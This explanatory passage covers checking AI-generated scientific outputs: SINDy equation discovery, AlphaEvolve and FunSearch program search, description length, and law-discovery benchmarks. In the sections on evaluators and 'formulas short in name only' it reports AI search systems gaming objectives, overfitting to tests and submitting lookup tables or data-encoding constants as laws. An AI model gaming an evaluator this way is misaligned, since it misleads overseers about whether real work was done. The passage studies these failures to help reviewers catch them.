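The resulting equation is readable, but it only partly meets the requirement for an inspectable output because a neural network defines its variables. One of them may be the pendulum's angle, a stretched version of the angle, or a mixture of angle and speed. To interpret the equation, a reader has to compare its variables with quantities whose meaning is already known.

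### What the overseer has to inspect

Before SINDy can return an equation, people must choose the library, the variables, the threshold, the treatment of noise and the range of conditions to record. An overseer has to inspect them because a poor choice can still produce an equation that looks reasonable.

Basiri and Nicholson tested SINDy on a pendulum using a library with powers of θ and v but no sine. The pendulum's speed v changes as dv/dt = −0.25v − 5 sin θ, where θ is its angle from the lowest point. SINDy replaced the missing sine with a term in θ and a term in θ³. On a new swing within the recorded range, the resulting equation predicted the rates of change almost perfectly (R² = 0.999, where 1 is perfect). But when Basiri and Nicholson used it to simulate a pendulum released from 174 degrees, almost upside down and beyond the recorded swings, the angle grew without limit.

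The simplest cubic approximation to the sine, θ − θ³/6, shows the cause. It falls to zero at about 140 degrees instead of 180 and then changes sign, so the simulated pendulum accelerates away from its resting point. A reader who knows that θ is an angle can catch the error without running a simulation. Turning a pendulum through 360 degrees puts it back where it was, so the force on it must repeat with every full turn, and a force made up of terms in θ and θ³ doesn't repeat.

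A poor choice of variable can be harder to spot. Suppose a population N grows as dN/dt = N − N² and levels off at N = 1. A library of powers of N contains both terms. If a scientist records the logarithm L = ln N instead, the same law becomes dL/dt = 1 − e^L, which no finite sum of powers of L can match exactly. With data from populations within 10 per cent of the limit and a threshold of 0.6, SINDy would return dL/dt = −L, which is accurate to about 5 per cent for those populations. This equation would look familiar because it is a form of the Gompertz law, which biologists use to describe tumour growth. But for a population at 1 per cent of the limit, the equation gives a growth rate of 4.6 instead of the true 0.99.

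A larger library does not solve the problem, because some of its terms may be almost indistinguishable on the recorded data. Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026), in *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, simulated one prey species, x₁, and two predators, x₂ and x₃. The library contained every true term. The true and recovered equations for the prey were:

True: dx₁/dt = 0.2x₁ − 0.118x₁² − 0.1x₁x₂ − 0.2x₁x₃
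Recovered: dx₁/dt = 0.119x₁³ − 0.273x₁²x₃

SINDy missed all four true terms and chose two wrong ones that vary in nearly the same way on these data. The wrong equation is half as long as the right one, so a preference for short equations would not have helped.

An ecologist could reject the result by setting the predator populations to zero in the equations. The prey then level off at about 1.7 under the true equation but multiply ever faster under the recovered one. The recovered equation for the predator x₂ has a similar flaw, because it usually gives a non-zero rate of change even when there are no x₂ predators to breed or die.

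Other substitutions leave no such clue. One of Basiri and Nicholson's oscillators has an unusual friction term, proportional to v cos θ. The recorded swings were small, so cos θ stayed close to 1, and their hybrid method replaced the term with one proportional to v in 118 of 160 runs. In 117 of those, the equation still predicted a new trajectory accurately. Friction proportional to speed is the textbook form, so the wrong equation looks more plausible than the right one. Telling the two equations apart would require recordings of larger swings.

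The choice of variables can also make terms exactly equivalent. In a standard model of epidemics, the susceptible, infected and recovered fractions of a population, S, I and R, always add up to 1. The term I therefore equals I² + SI + IR, so the same law has many correct forms. Leaving out a variable is worse. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) applied SINDy to a model of an oscillating chemical reaction. The paper reports that SINDy recovered the equations exactly from clean data on all three variables. With one variable missing, SINDy failed to reproduce the oscillations, even with terms up to degree eight.

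Whether the threshold removes a term depends on the units, although the final equation does not show this. In the Lorenz system, the coefficient of xz is −1. If a scientist multiplies all three variables by 100, as when changing from metres to centimetres, the coefficient becomes −0.01. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the term in the first case and delete it in the second. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) therefore recommends rescaling the terms when their sizes differ greatly.

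Tests on systems with known equations can hide the difficulty of choosing a threshold, because the testers can use the true coefficients to set it. *Robust Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics via Least Trimmed Squares* (2026), for example, set the threshold at no more than half the smallest true coefficient. Someone studying an unknown system has to choose it another way, such as by trying many values and comparing the resulting equations on data not used in the fit.

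### How accurate is it?

In the largest early test, now mainly of historical interest, Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran several versions of SINDy on 70 chaotic systems (*Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*). They recorded every variable and included every true term in the library. On clean data, most versions regularly found coefficients with errors below 1 per cent. With 1 per cent noise, the standard version typically predicted the rates of change to within 10 per cent for only a few systems. For eight systems, its equations produced no new trajectory that resembled the real behaviour.

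The weak form found the coefficients much more accurately, even on clean data. Accuracy depended little on how chaotic a system was. It also depended little on how long the equations were, provided that the library contained their terms.

*MDBench* (Ziaei Bideh, Georgievska and Gryak, 2025) compared 12 methods, including SINDy and expression search, on 63 systems that change only over time and 14 that also vary over space. Genetic programming, the approach behind PySR, had the lowest errors on the systems that change only over time. Methods that use a candidate library, such as SINDy, had the lowest errors on those that also vary over space and were generally more robust to noise. These results are based on predicted rates of change, which can be accurate even when the equation is wrong.

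Basiri and Nicholson checked whether each method found the true terms, as well as whether it predicted well. They ran each method 960 times, on six systems with noise from zero to 20 per cent. Their hybrid, AutoSINDy, builds the library of terms automatically. It uses PySR to suggest formulas, breaks these into terms and removes near-duplicates, and weak-form SINDy then chooses from the rest. In the table, a run counts as predicting well if its R² for the rates of change on a new trajectory exceeds 0.99. The term score is the number of true terms found, divided by the total number of true terms plus the number of wrong terms added.

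| Method | Runs that predict well | The same, at 20% noise | Average term score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSINDy | 89.7% | 67.5% | 0.78 |
| Standard SINDy | 45.0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Weak-form SINDy | 25.9% | 1.7% | 0.10 |
| PySR | 22.3% | 1.7% | 0.49 |

Standard SINDy predicted well about twice as often as PySR, but its term score was less than half of PySR's. A user who ranked the two by their predictions would therefore choose SINDy, even though its equations were usually further from the true ones.

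SINDy scored low largely because its library had 50 terms per equation for systems with two variables. On noisy data from one oscillator, standard SINDy typically returned equations with 274 operations, too many to inspect usefully, when the true equations need 6. With clean data and a small library of powers, both SINDy versions typically predicted well on all six systems, but choosing such a library requires some idea of the answer. The PySR scores are also lower than they might be, because Basiri and Nicholson limited its formulas to eight parts and several of the true equations are longer.

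### Compared with searching over expressions

SINDy is much faster than expression search. In Basiri and Nicholson's test, standard SINDy typically took 0.65 seconds on a laptop and PySR took 22 seconds. Kaptanoglu and colleagues needed about four seconds of processor time per system, compared with roughly 200 hours in an earlier study that mostly used genetic programming. This speed is useful for oversight because a reviewer can repeat an analysis hundreds of times with different thresholds, libraries and portions of the data, and see which terms remain.

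Expression search can find a wider range of laws than SINDy, which can adjust the number in front of a term but not a number inside it. To find sin(2.3x), SINDy needs that exact function in its library, whereas PySR can build the sine and fit the 2.3. Similarly, a library of whole-number powers would miss the a^1.5 in Kepler's law.

PySR's users choose the operations and the maximum length of a formula, while SINDy's users have to choose the terms themselves. That takes more knowledge of the subject, and the list of terms soon becomes unmanageable. With ten variables instead of three, there are 3,003 products up to degree five per equation, and the list grows further when several fields interact. But when the list is short, a reviewer can read all of it. The 56 terms used for the Lorenz system take a minute to read, and a reviewer can notice, for example, that there is no sine among them.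 PySR's possible formulas are far too numerous to read through.

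## When can a program serve as a checkable scientific claim?

A formula such as Kepler's law applies in the same way every time. Some processes run in steps, each depending on what happened before. A program can describe such a process because it can contain conditions, loops and memory.

Suppose people repeatedly press one of four keys and receive between 1 and 100 points each time. The lines below update the value that a person attaches to each key. They simplify a rule from *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026).

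```
for key in keys:
    if key == chosen:
        value[key] = reward
    else:
        value[key] = value[key] + 0.2 * (average - value[key])
```

When the person presses a key, the reward it gives replaces the key's old value. The values of the other three keys move towards the recent average reward, here by a fifth of the distance each time. If a key last gave 80 points and the average stays at 50, its value falls to 74, then 69.2, then about 65.4. In practice the average changes too, so a single formula for the value would need another term for every round that has passed, while the program stays five lines long.

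*Program synthesis* is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or scores well on a test. In one established method, a synthesiser generates a program that fits some examples, such as the input "abc" with the output "cba". A verifier then searches for an input on which the program fails and adds any it finds to the examples for the next attempt. Many recent systems use a language model to write the candidate programs.

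### How the search works

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from May 2025, is a prominent example. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns a score.
2. The system picks a parent program and some other good programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
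3. A language model proposes edits to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, usually on small cases first, and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database, where it may become a parent in a later round.

PySR evolves formulas similarly, but its mutations are random, while a language model can draw on what it has learned about programming. The evaluator determines which programs survive, so a bad suggestion does little harm if the evaluator rejects it.

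AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch (2023), became known for a result on cap sets. The result concerns a grid of 6,561 points with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a selection of these points with no three on a line, where lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the opposite side. The language model wrote only a function that ranked the points. A fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. This produced a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

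Anyone can confirm the result without reading the function. Each pair of points lies on exactly one line, so a computer only has to check, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point on the line is not in the set. Reading the code helped the researchers decide where to search. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they noticed symmetries in some of the high-scoring programs and then restricted a search to symmetric solutions.

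AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, including matrices of complex numbers, with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. Such a method is a list of coefficients, and it is correct if they reproduce a table of 4,096 zeros and ones. The evaluator rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers so that the check would be exact and an approximate solution could not pass.

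In both cases the program only served to find a mathematical object. The program that found the 48-multiplication method contains many improvised tricks, such as replacing some values at random during the search. Nobody has to justify these tricks, because the method's correctness doesn't depend on how the program found it.

AlphaEvolve can also give a reader more code to read than FunSearch does. FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines.

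### A seven-line rule in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve has also produced programs that people use directly. Google's scheduling system, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, that processing power goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a seven-line function that scores each machine for a given job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

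Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score.

A reader can work out what this rule does. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use the same share of the free processors and the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 20 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would take half of the free memory and leave 18 processors with only 8 gigabytes.

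A reader can also see that the function would divide by zero if a job requested no processing capacity, because c would then be zero. The code misleadingly calls c and m "residuals", which suggests what is left over. They are the shares that the job takes, so a reader has to follow the arithmetic to understand them.

Novikov and colleagues evolved the rule in a simulator of Google's data centres and tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google introduced the rule everywhere, it recovered a measured average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) said in May that the rule had been in use for more than a year. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found capable of running the job, which limits the damage that a bad rule could do.

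The alternative was deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make these choices by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues say they chose the code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Since the readable code also performed better, the case does not show that engineers would give up performance to understand a system. The report gives no figures comparing the two methods.

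### Programs that predict choices

The scheduler's rule only has to work, but a program that describes how an animal learns is a claim about something nobody can observe directly.

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used FunSearch to look for such programs. Their data came from 862 people, 20 rats and 347 fruit flies that chose repeatedly between options with changing rewards. The language model wrote the programs, and a conventional optimiser fitted their constants to each subject. For all three species, the programs predicted choices better than the best expert-written models. Castro and colleagues judged the programs easy to interpret as hypotheses about learning.

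Kasenberg and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, repeated the exercise with AlphaEvolve on five datasets, one of them from monkeys. They measured fit by the average probability a program gave to the subject's actual choice. The best-fitting programs beat the expert-written models by 5.8 percentage points on the human data and by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the other four datasets. Overall, these programs predicted about as well as neural networks, unlike the programs found by earlier searches of this kind.

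However, these programs were too long and repetitive to understand easily. They had 2.7 times as many lines as the expert-written models and almost 13 times the Halstead effort. This score uses the number and variety of symbols in a program to estimate how hard it is to understand. For example, "value = reward" scores about 2, while the standard learning rule "value = value + rate × (reward − value)" scores about 84.

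Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second search for simpler programs that kept a fixed share of the best program's advantage over the expert-written model.

| Program | Share of the advantage it had to keep | Halstead effort, compared with the best-fitting program | How well the researchers could understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | – | 100% | With difficulty |
| High floor | 90% | 30% | Often not fully |
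| Medium floor | 75% | 14% | Fully, with moderate effort |
| Low floor | 50% | 10% | Readily |

The easiest programs to read could therefore lose up to half of the improvement. They were still a good choice because they were on average simpler than the expert-written models, and nearly all of the evolved programs (54 of 58) fitted the data significantly better than those models. The researchers used their own readability ratings and did not test whether other readers could find mistakes.

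The researchers read the programs for the human data carefully, and at first they thought the chosen key's value was updated by the standard learning rule, which moves the value part of the way towards the reward. They discovered their mistake when an automatic procedure simplified parts of the program and showed that the new reward could replace the old value, as in the five lines above.

This difference changes how earlier rewards should affect the next choice. A large reward on the last press makes a person more likely to press the same key again. A large reward from an earlier press of that key no longer counts towards its value, but it does raise the average towards which the other keys drift. Earlier rewards should therefore encourage people to switch, whereas under the standard rule they encourage people to stay. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found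 it.

This is good evidence that the program captures something real, because no one had written the pattern into the search. But the evidence came from the same dataset, and a different mechanism might produce the same pattern. Kasenberg and colleagues call the programs candidate hypotheses and suggest testing them with new experiments, including brain recordings. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes another system, which adds some of the evaluation steps that human modellers normally carry out.

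### Programs that agents write as they explore

An AI agent can also choose which observations to make while it is writing the program. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in games without telling them the rules. The agent writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The surrounding software replays every past action through the program and reports any wrong predictions, and the agent uses these to revise the program. The agent then uses the program to search for a plan, which it carries out one action at a time. If an action has an unexpected result, the software cancels the rest of the plan.

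On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar settings, the agent scored 99.2 per cent with the model Claude Fable 5, which scored 58.7 per cent with ordinary coding tools. The score reflects how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

Zeng and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered, using the older Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9 per cent. The score fell to 58.8 per cent when the agent described the rules in prose instead of code, and to 62.3 per cent when it wrote code but could not replay the history. In one game without replay, the agent made a change that improved its predictions for the current level but cut the program's agreement with the whole history from 97.7 to 65.2 per cent.

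These results support checking programs by running them, rather than by reading them. A computer can test a program against thousands of observations, which it cannot do with a paragraph of prose. But passing shows only that the program has matched the observations so far. In one run without the check after each action, the agent assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once. After its first wrong prediction, it took another 42 actions, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

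### Programs extracted from networks

Distillation can produce programs as well as formulas. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 62 simple tasks such as adding binary numbers. They translated each network's internal state into whole numbers or bits, then used symbolic regression to find how these changed at each step. For binary addition, the network only has to store whether to carry a 1. The method produced a correct Python program for 32 of the tasks, but the networks were tiny compared with a language model.

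For large models, researchers can ignore the internal numbers and look for programs that reproduce the outputs. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They gave a language model a correct program and a wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would give that answer. They ran every edited program and kept only those that reproduced the wrong answer exactly.

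Programs reproduced about half of the errors made by people and about half of those made by AI models. In one puzzle, the correct rule selects the least common object, but a program that selects the rightmost object reproduces a common mistake. The mistake is understandable because the rightmost rule also fits the first two of the three examples.

Such a program is still weaker evidence about an AI system than one extracted from its internal state. A typical wrong answer from a person matched two different programs, and the method cannot determine which one the person followed, if either. LeGris and colleagues present each program as a rule that a person or model may have applied, and do not claim to describe how anyone inferred it.

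### What readable code can hide

Fitted constants can hide a wrong mechanism. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) compared several AI systems on simulated chemical reactions. In one reaction, an inhibitor slowed an enzyme, and the rate rose with temperature according to a standard exponential law. A competing system instead returned a product of powers, with temperature raised to the power 25.804 and a constant of 1.49 × 10⁻⁶⁹.

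The formula fits on one line, but its numbers do not correspond to anything in the reaction. Near 37 °C, the very large exponent on temperature makes the rate rise by about 9 per cent per degree, which approximates the exponential law, and the tiny constant scales the enormous result back down. A reader can show that the formula is wrong by setting the inhibitor concentration to zero. The formula then gives a rate of either zero or infinity, whereas the real reaction would run faster. In the extreme case, the constants hold all of the content, as when an agent submits a lookup table as a law.

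Much of what these searches achieve also comes from adjusting constants. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve and found that the most common type of edit was adjusting numbers. The researchers also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard optimiser to adjust only their constants. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the run's final result. Readers therefore can't assume that every difference between an early and a late version of a program reflects a new idea.

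Many other details of a program are accidental. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a language model the same prompt that had led to a breakthrough, it almost never wrote the same program again, but the new program typically scored about three-quarters as high as the original.

A call to a software library can hide much more than a constant can. One line can run thousands of lines that other people wrote, and a score such as Halstead effort counts only the few symbols in the call. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, edits that added a library were the most likely to improve the score, although the automatic labels for these edits were unreliable. A reader may have good reason to trust a well-tested library, but trusting it doesn't amount to inspecting its code.

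A program can also build or load a neural network. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. People can read the code of such a model, but most of what it has learned is in the network's numerical weights.

Length is the most obvious obstacle to checking a program. Google's scheduling rule has seven lines and no conditions, so every job goes through the same calculation. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions can take more than a million routes. Schema's program for a large three-dimensional maze grew to 2,012 lines after about 20,000 actions. A person could read one of its functions, such as the rule that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way. But to predict what the whole program would do in a new room, they would also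 need to know how all the functions affect one another, and running the program would probably be easier.

It is also mathematically impossible to build a checker that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a negative mass. With such a checker, you could take any program that prints nothing, add a final line that prints a negative mass, and find out whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for all programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except those whose answer is the same for all programs.

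The theorem rules out an automatic inspector that works for any code an AI system may submit, but it does not stop anyone from understanding a particular program. The scheduling rule, for example, has no loops, so it always finishes, and ordinary algebra is enough to analyse it.

### Tests, small languages and specifications

One remedy is to restrict the language. LeGris and colleagues used a small language made for coloured-grid puzzles, so their programs consist of operations such as "rotate" and "find the least common colour". They also removed every line that did not affect the answer. If a language allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, all its programs are guaranteed to finish. But a restricted language may not be able to express the true mechanism, just as SINDy cannot find a term missing from its library.

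Unit tests run one part of a program at a time on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They take little effort and catch many mistakes, but only on the inputs somebody thought to try. For example, Kasenberg and colleagues asked a language model to make their simplified programs more readable, then checked that the programs still did the same thing by comparing outputs on 100 random sequences of ten trials. This test would have missed any difference that appeared only after the tenth trial.

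When AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the code for running a transformer model, the researchers compared each new version with the original on random inputs during the search. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This is a much stronger result than agreement on random inputs, but it was possible because the original code already defined the correct output.

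A formal specification plays the same role when there is no original to compare with. It defines what must be true of the output for every input, and a machine-checked proof can sometimes show that a program meets it. But the specification can be incomplete. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

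Scientists can specify some requirements for a program in advance, such as that a population never becomes negative or that an isolated system conserves energy. But if they are studying how rats learn, they cannot specify that in advance, because it is what they are trying to find out. Tests and proofs can show that a program does what its writer intended and respects known constraints, but only new observations can show that rats learn the way the program describes.

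People need to inspect the evaluator too, because the search will favour programs that score well even if they don't do what people want. *AI Finds A Way* reports that FunSearch sometimes produced programs that gamed its objective. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for competitive programming problems on private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints they needed to guide it towards valid solutions.

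The evaluator for a cap set is a few lines long, and a person needs to read only those lines to check the result. The data-centre rule's evaluator was a simulation of Google's computers, which is far more complicated than the rule. Reading the rule's seven lines cannot show whether the simulation was accurate, so the measurements made after Google introduced the rule were an essential part of the evidence.

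## Is a short formula that fits the data likely to be true?

A wrong formula can fit the data by luck if a search tries enough formulas. It can also fit because it approximates the right formula over the range of the recorded data. Preferring short formulas protects well against luck but much less against approximation, because an approximation can be shorter than the right formula.

### Why short formulas rarely fit by luck

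Suppose a search writes formulas with eight symbols: a variable, a constant, the four arithmetic operations, powers and logarithms. If we ignore the values of the constants, it can write at most 512 formulas with three symbols and about 134 million with nine. Suppose also that each wrong formula has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test of fit. The chance that any wrong three-symbol formula passes is then about 1 in 2,000, whereas about 134 wrong nine-symbol formulas should pass.

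This argument assumes only that there are few short formulas, not that nature is simple. But it works only if researchers fix the list of symbols before looking at the data. A researcher who keeps adding operations until something fits has searched a much larger set of formulas than the final one suggests.

Long formulas also tend to fail outside the range of the data. A cubic polynomial has four adjustable constants, so it can fit the periods of Venus, the Earth, Mars and Jupiter exactly. At Neptune's distance, the same polynomial gives a period of about minus 290 years, while Kepler's P = a^1.5 correctly gives about 165 years. But shortness alone is not enough, since P = a is even shorter and gives 30 years.

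### Minimum description length

The principle of *minimum description length*, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, puts accuracy and simplicity on one scale. It favours the formula with the smallest total of

bits to write the formula + bits to write its errors on the data.

A bit is one binary digit. Anyone who has the formula and the list of its errors can reconstruct the data exactly, so the combined length of the formula and the list, in bits, measures how much the formula compresses the data.

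With eight symbols available, each symbol in a formula takes 3 bits. We can allow another 10 bits for the value of each constant, enough to choose among 1,024 values. P = a has one symbol after the equals sign, so it takes 3 bits. P = a^1.5 has three, one of which is a constant, so it takes 19 bits.

Larger errors take more bits to record. If the errors follow a bell curve, each takes about log₂(typical error ÷ rounding unit) + 2 bits. The periods of the four planets are rounded to a thousandth of a year. P = a is typically off by 3.3 years, or about 3,300 units, so recording its errors takes nearly 14 bits per planet. P = a^1.5 is off by about 3 units, so recording its errors takes fewer than 4 bits per planet.

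| | P = a | P = a^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the formula | 3 | 19 |
| Bits for the errors on four planets | 55 | 15 |
| **Total** | **58** | **34** |

Counting both the formula and its errors, Kepler's law takes 24 fewer bits than P = a, although its formula is longer. The cubic polynomial has a longer total because the formula alone takes 79 bits. If each extra bit halves a formula's prior probability, as in the "Scientist AI" proposal of Bengio and colleagues, the 24-bit difference makes a^1.5 about 17 million times as probable as P = a. This ratio compares only those two formulas, and a third might be more probable than either.

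The principle also explains why more data help. A constant that fits only noise saves about 0.7 bits on average, however many measurements there are, which is less than the 10 bits needed to state it. A constant that captures a real effect saves a little on every measurement, so with enough measurements it saves more than 10 bits. The choice of symbols changes a formula's length by a fixed amount, which matters a good deal when the data cover four planets but hardly at all when they cover four thousand.

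### When noise hides the right formula

By the same arithmetic, a true formula can have a longer total description than a false one. P = a^1.5 takes 16 more bits to write than P = a. If the measured periods had random errors of more than about 0.2 years (two and a half months), the better fit of P = a^1.5 would save fewer than 16 bits over four planets, so the false formula, P = a, would have the shorter total description. With forty planets spread over the same range, the errors would have to exceed a year for this to happen.

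Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023) found in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* that when noise is low, the true formula has the shortest description and a thorough enough search can find it. Above a certain level of noise, a simpler false formula has a shorter description, and no method can return the true one except by luck or with information beyond the data.

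Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also found that choosing formulas by their probability given the data led to the best predictions on both sides of the limit, so a reader cannot tell from good predictions which side of it the data are on. A reviewer can get some idea by simulating data from the proposed formula, adding as much noise as the real instruments produce, and running the search again. If the search cannot recover the formula that generated the simulated data, its success on the real data is little evidence that the formula is true.

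### Rival laws that fit equally well

Even perfect measurements can fit two different laws equally well. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of an object circling a centre at a constant distance. The pull on it might weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to the distance, as a spring's does. Either law can supply the required pull at that one distance, so even an endless recording without noise cannot show which law is correct.

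Another experiment can distinguish the two laws by measuring the pull at twice the distance, where it falls to a quarter under the inverse-square law and doubles under the spring law. Without that experiment, a parsimony constraint would favor the spring law, because r is a shorter expression than 1/r². Kepler's data could rule out the spring law, because his planets orbit at different distances and that law would give them all the same period.

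In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many neural networks on the same physics problems, from different random starting points, to see whether they would learn the same theory. The networks tended to converge as the training data included more kinds of physical system, although they sometimes formed separate groups. Some learned a Hamiltonian theory and others a Lagrangian one. These two formulations describe the same motion in ordinary mechanics, so neither group need be wrong. The spring and gravity laws describe different motion, and this is the kind of disagreement that matters to an overseer.

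*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that underdetermination is normal in the subjects where AI is most useful. Researchers there have many indirect measurements but few direct ones, and many incompatible mechanisms produce nearly the same relationships in the data. The paper adds that language models tend to reduce large sets of equivalent explanations to one. A reader who sees only that explanation has no reason to suspect that others fit the data as well.

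PySR's Pareto front partly protects against overlooking a rival formula, but it keeps only the most accurate formula at each length. If two formulas have the same length and almost the same accuracy, it drops the slightly less accurate one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that an AI system faced with equivalent mechanisms design an experiment to distinguish between them.

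Some apparent failures of AI agents are also caused by the data. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) points out that earlier AI systems for science do not appear to test whether they have stalled because they propose poor laws or because the data do not contain the answer. It proposes a test that keeps one law fixed and changes only how the agent may observe it. The data can identify the law under one way of observing but provably cannot under the other, where an agent could succeed only by guessing.

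### How often a good fit is bad science

The largest body of evidence on real data comes from SciLaws-Bench, the 118 problems that Huang and colleagues gave to fourteen models. The problems draw on 381 papers and about eight million data points. For each problem, the researchers compiled scientific requirements from the literature, such as how a law must behave in extreme conditions.

In the first of two tests, an agent received existing data and proposed a law. The fit score is 50 per cent for matching the best published formula and 100 per cent for perfect prediction. The validity score is the share of the requirements that the law meets. In the second test, the agent chose measurements from a simulator that ran on a hidden variant of a published law. The structure score is 50 per cent for finding the published form and 100 per cent for also finding all of the added structure. The table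 shows five of the models.

| Model | Fit | Validity | Hidden structure | Failed the check for lookup tables and excess constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3% | 82.9% | 72.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1% | 74.6% | 50.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0% | 81.3% | 49.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 80.9% | 48.1% | 4.2% |

On problems from current research, GPT-6's formulas were on average about level with the best published ones. But formulas that fitted the data better were not necessarily more valid. Gemini 3.5 Flash fitted the data better than GPT-5.6 Sol but met fewer of the requirements for validity.

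Across 9,279 pairs of submissions, the better-fitting law was also the more valid one in only 53.6 per cent of cases, with ties in validity counted as half. Counting ties this way pulls the figure towards 50 per cent, so it somewhat understates how informative fit is when two laws differ in validity. Agreement rose to 66.4 per cent when the laws differed in fit by at least 40 points on the scale above. Fit can therefore help a reader discard very poor laws, but it is not a reliable way to choose among good ones. For example, the formula for neutron capture by gold that contained the invented resonance was its model's best fit to the data.

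A formula that fits the data well may still be wrong, even if a strong model produced it. Across the fourteen models, those with better average fit also recovered more of the hidden structure (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). Across the problems that GPT-6 attempted, the correlation was 0.06. GPT-5.5 beat the published formula on real data for the Keeling curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but recovered only the general trend in the simulated version. On the Sellmeier equation, which describes how light bends in a transparent material, GPT-5.5 did worse than the published formula on real data but recovered the hidden law completely in the simulated version.

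Asking the model to pick its best law helps little. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini choose among five of its laws for each problem. In 60 per cent of cases, another of the five was no worse than the one it chose on either fit or validity, and better on at least one.

The requirements come from published papers, so they may omit something important, and a law that corrected a mistake in the literature could lose marks for the correction.

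### Formulas that are short in name only

When a rule rewards short formulas, a search may satisfy the rule without finding a law. For example, an agent may submit a lookup table, or a formula with so many fitted constants that it can match any data.

A single constant can do the same job if it has enough digits. Write the periods of the four planets in thousandths of a year, as 00615, 01000, 01881 and 11862, and join them to make

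c = 0.00615010000188111862.

A short program that shifts the decimal point in c and keeps five digits at a time returns every period exactly, but it contains no astronomy. PySR's standard complexity score would still count c as one part, the same as the 1.5 in Kepler's law. Limiting the number of constants closes this loophole only if the limit also covers their digits.

Measuring description length closes this loophole. Storing the data inside the formula saves nothing, because it only moves bits from the errors to the formula. Twenty decimal digits take about 66 bits, which is more than it takes to encode all four errors of P = a and almost twice the total for Kepler's law.

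Huang and colleagues gave a validity score of zero to any law that failed their check for such tricks. The failure rates in the table above do not show that any model set out to evade the rule, since an agent that keeps adding constants to reduce the error will produce the same kind of formula. The intent makes no difference to the reader, because either way the submission is a table of values written as a law.

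### Familiar laws and altered ones

A formula may also look right because it is familiar, both to readers and from the model's training data. That familiarity is useful evidence if the textbook law applies but misleading otherwise. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by changing known laws in 12 areas of physics to make 324 problems and letting agents experiment on the simulated systems.

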